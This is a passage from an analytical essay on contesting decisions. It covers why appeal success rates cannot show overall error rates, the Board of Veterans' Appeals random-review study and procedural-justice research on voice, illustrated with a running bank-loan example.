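| Changed by an independent body | Not covered | 65% | 86%, probably including defaults |
| Original decision automated? | Not recorded | No, officials decide | Mostly, at least at TikTok |

Some appeals procedures let people ask for another review but give them little room to state their grounds. The European Commission has made a preliminary finding against Meta's procedure for challenging moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. One concern was that Facebook and Instagram users apparently could not explain their appeals or attach evidence.

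### Why successful appeals don't reveal the error rate

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 loan applications, ten applicants appeal, and the bank overturns eight of those refusals. The appeals don't show how many of the other 990 refusals were wrong, so they can't support a critic's claim that 80 percent of all the refusals were wrong, or the bank's claim that only eight were.

If $a$ is the share of refusals that people appeal, $s$ is the share of appeals that succeed and $u$ is the unknown error rate among the other refusals, then the overall error rate is

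$$e = a s + (1-a)\,u$$

The bank's error rate is $0.008 + 0.99u$, where $u$ is the share of the other 990 refusals that were wrong. The rate is therefore 0.8 percent if none of them were wrong and 99.8 percent if all of them were. The same calculation for Medicare Advantage gives a range from 9 to 98 percent, even if every appeal reached the right result.

How many of the remaining refusals were wrong depends on who appeals. If only people with strong evidence appeal, the bank may have been right about nearly everyone else. If people appeal because they have a lawyer or a free afternoon, the remaining refusals could be wrong as often as the ones people appealed, and about 790 people would have lost loans they should have had. The people with the best cases might be the least likely to appeal, perhaps because they are ill or can't wait for a decision. Benefit tribunals in Britain took an average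 of 37 weeks to dispose of a case in the spring of 2026, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*.

Success rates are also a poor target. If the bank made appealing easier, 100 people might appeal and 40 might win. The success rate would fall from 80 to 40 percent, even though the bank would be correcting five times as many mistakes. Success rates are also hard to compare between organisations. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser reversed 51.0 percent of the refusals that people appealed and Centene reversed 95.5 percent. Centene may refuse care more hastily, or its doctors may leave out documents more often.

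Appeals can still establish a minimum number of errors. TikTok claims 97.6 percent precision for its automated decisions, which would mean about 2.5 million mistakes among its automated removals in the second half of 2025. In the same six months, it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, according to Maynard's figures. The complaints may cover decisions that the removal figures leave out, so the numbers don't necessarily conflict. But TikTok would have to explain the difference before anyone relied on the 97.6 percent.

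To estimate how many errors nobody appealed, the bank could have an independent reviewer decide a random 100 of the 990 other refusals afresh. If 20 were wrong, the bank could estimate that about 198 of the 990 were wrong, though with a sample of 100 the true number could easily be anywhere from about 120 to 275.

The audit would also show whether the right people were objecting. Adding the eight successful appeals gives about 206 wrong refusals. Eight of those 206 applicants appealed, or 3.9 percent, compared with two of the 794 who had been rightly refused, or 0.25 percent. Wrongly refused applicants would therefore be about 15 times as likely to object, which would meet the second of the four conditions. Yet 96 percent of the errors would remain, because so few of the wrongly refused applicants appealed.

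An audit can also miss errors, because the reviewer sees only the file. If the file shows a career break but doesn't mention parental leave, the refusal would look sound. To find these errors, the bank would have to ask the applicants in its sample which facts were wrong or missing.

### Random reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

US veterans who are unhappy with a decision about their benefits can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide tens of thousands of cases a year. Veterans who lose there can appeal to a separate court. For nearly 15 years, a team of staff attorneys checked a random 5 to 10 percent of the judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote a memo so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

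The attorneys checked a random selection of drafts, so any later difference between checked and unchecked decisions would show the effect of checking. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) compared the two groups in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Checking had no appreciable effect. Veterans appealed against checked and unchecked decisions at about the same rate, and the court was about as likely to reverse or send back either kind.

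The attorneys seem to have overlooked most of what the court objected to. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers, reports that the attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate in the same decisions. Even a judge who corrected every error the attorneys flagged could not have reduced the reversal rate by much.

The reviewers also had a reason to be lenient, because each error they recorded lowered the "accuracy rate" that the Board reported to Congress as between 91 and 95 percent. Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the review was probably ineffective by design, because measuring accuracy this way worked against correcting errors. Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, add that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with "the appearance of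 accuracy". David Ames, who had run the review office, came to suspect that its work was not helping veterans, according to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*.

When veterans appealed Board decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court reversed or returned about three-quarters of them. Veterans presumably appealed the worse decisions, so this figure can't be taken as the error rate for all the decisions the attorneys passed. The court also often returns a case just to get a better explanation, so a return doesn't mean that the veteran should have won. The comparison between randomly checked and unchecked decisions is the strongest evidence that the review failed, because it avoids the first of these problems.

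The Board later changed parts of the process but kept some of its weaknesses. Curda (2023) described them in *VA Disability Benefits*, testimony to Congress for its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The reviewers looked only for errors they considered "undebatable", and they told the judge only if a majority of the team and its chief agreed. In the 2022 fiscal year, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts of one type, or 8 percent. The judge could ignore their feedback, and the Board didn't track whether anyone corrected the errors. Between 2019 and 2022, the court returned at least part of over 80 percent of the cases that reached it, usually because the Board had not adequately explained its decisions. The Board had not analysed why this kept happening.

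A bank that plans to add a reviewer to its loan decisions could run into the same problem as the Board. If the reviewer's findings also count towards a published accuracy rate, the bank has a motive to find few mistakes. To counter this, the bank could have someone outside the lending department calculate the rate, and judge the reviewers by how many real errors they catch.

The study provides less evidence about what happens when people object, because no veteran pointed the attorneys to a particular fault in the draft. The attorneys had to search case files that can run to thousands of pages. A veteran who could write "this report describes my other knee" would make the error much easier to find, but a reviewer who preferred not to record errors might still explain it away.

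### Whether individual appeals can repair a system

Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026), writing about US civil courts, argue that due process requires more than giving chances to take part to people "with the capacity to seize them". Most people in these courts have no lawyer, they often face an opponent who does, and errors are common. They conclude that courts should also take responsibility for the overall accuracy of their decisions. At the imaginary bank, that would mean looking for the errors in decisions about the 990 applicants who never appealed.

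*Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication* defends individual appeals because they can expose problems an agency has failed to fix. For example, if an agency's guidance distorts decisions about disability benefits, a federal court that sees the resulting cases can push the agency to correct the guidance, so one successful appeal can help people who never objected.

These positions are compatible if someone studies why objections keep succeeding. The veterans' court repeatedly returned cases for inadequate explanations, but the Board did not study the causes, so each return led mainly to more work on that one case. An argument graph would make such patterns easier to see. A bank could count how often applicants successfully disputed the career-break rule and require the manager responsible to review it after, say, the fifth time. The count would still miss rules that harm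 people who rarely appeal, so the bank would also need the random audit.

### Why people value being heard

Veterans who have a hearing before the Board do better than those who don't, but CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* attributes this to differences between the cases, not to the hearing. A hearing might still matter to a veteran who loses, because psychologists have found that procedures seem fairer when people have a chance to express their views, which they call *voice*.

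*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports the experiment that best separates the effect of having a say from the effect of influencing the decision. An experimenter set students a target for a task. Some students could give their opinion beforehand, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure as fairest, but those who spoke only afterwards, when the target was already fixed, still rated it fairer than those who had no say did.

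Feeling more in control explained only part of this effect. People seem to value having a say partly because it may get them a better result and partly for its own sake, perhaps because being listened to is a sign of respect. However, the students had little at stake. A person who has lost a disability benefit may care much more about whether speaking changes anything.

The finding is troubling because a bank could add a comment box to its final refusal letters, read none of the comments and still seem fairer to the people it refused.

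In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people how fair a loan decision process seemed, varying whether it included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations improved people's view of the information the applicant received, and the ability to contest improved their view of the procedure. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either, although it is the safeguard that laws most often require.

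The participants were judging a scenario, so their ratings reflect the prospect of contesting a decision, not the results of doing so. Their wishes also conflicted. They favoured human involvement but also quick decisions, and they wanted the lender to consider personal circumstances while treating everyone consistently. An exception for parental leave takes personal circumstances into account, but it is consistent only if every parent gets it.

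In a later study, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people about algorithms that enforce public policy, then ran an experiment with 223 others. They varied the human decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of its data. Only the profile affected how able, well-meaning and honest participants thought the decision-maker was, which in turn affected how fair they thought the decision was. So people may care less about whether a human is involved than about whether that human seems competent and honest. This concern is sensible, but giving reviewers impressive job titles could satisfy it without improving their reviews.

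Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation in an online experiment. None made the decision seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, and none made people feel more in control. The paper's title, *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, quotes one explanation. Having a say may help only when people believe someone is listening, which they may doubt more readily about a large platform than about an experimenter in the same room.

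### What people want from contesting a decision

Vaccaro and colleagues also read participants' appeals. Many participants disputed the decision itself, but others objected to automated moderation, to the system's inconsistency or to moderating content at all. People could not raise these objections on a screen that let them dispute only the premises of their own case. Our applicant might accept every fact in her file and the rule about career breaks, and still object to a machine deciding whether she gets a loan.

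*Contestability for Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes design workshops with people from communities that had had trouble with moderation. In their designs, participants asked for better communication, more compassion and moderators who represented their communities. Of these, only better communication resembles what an argument graph offers, and it depends on somebody replying.

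People also differ on what contesting is for. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analyses submissions from people and organisations about Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, which made contestability one of its principles. Submitters disagreed about what the principle required, but they generally treated it as protection for individuals, much like an appeal against a human decision. This view leaves little room for correcting the decision rule for later applicants.

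In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked people to choose between review processes. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They thought a process was fairest if it gave them the best chance of winning, let the reviewer understand their situation fully and accurately, involved a human and treated them with dignity.

The strongest argument for letting people dispute single premises is that they want to be accurately understood. An applicant who writes "the break was parental leave" next to the relevant line knows that the bank has seen her correction in the right place, which a general complaint form can't assure her. But she might find a list of premises cold, particularly if she wanted to explain her circumstances in her own words. The bank could also let her write her own account, then ask her to confirm which premises it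 disputes.

Applicants' wish for the best chance of winning an appeal is less useful to a designer, because rightly and wrongly refused applicants share it, and a bank could satisfy them all by granting every appeal. The preference for human review also doesn't show that humans review well, and most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges did not review well.

### When being heard hides a review that changes nothing

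Defenders of giving people a voice can fairly say that it has purposes besides correcting errors. At a well-run bank, most people who appeal might have been rightly refused a loan. A good procedure can still give them a clear explanation and a reply to what they said. If that makes the refusal easier to accept, it has helped them without making anyone else worse off.

A sham procedure could also make people feel fairly treated. A bank that read every objection and a bank that read none might receive equally good fairness ratings, at least until customers compared their experiences. The second bank would also hear fewer complaints, because people who believe someone has considered their case have less reason to go to a regulator or a newspaper. The Board's accuracy rate had a similar effect on Congress, which was supposed to supervise the Board.

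Giving people a say can also backfire when they find out that it made no difference. In the 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues described a "frustration effect", in which people who had a say and then received a poor result felt worse than people who had no say. It appeared in some of their experiments, such as when participants learned that others also thought the result unfair. This frustration may protect applicants a little from a process that ignores objections, but only if they can see how other people fared, because someone with a single refused loan can't tell whether the bank rejects every objection or just hers.

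A reply to each disputed premise would give her more information. If she had written that the break was parental leave, the bank could answer that it accepts this, has removed the career-break argument and still refuses the loan because of her existing debts. She might dislike that answer, but she could check it, unlike "We have carefully considered your comments." If the bank only wants comments to improve its future rules, it should tell her that they can't change her own result. Otherwise she might mistake the comment box for an appeal and miss the deadline for a real one.
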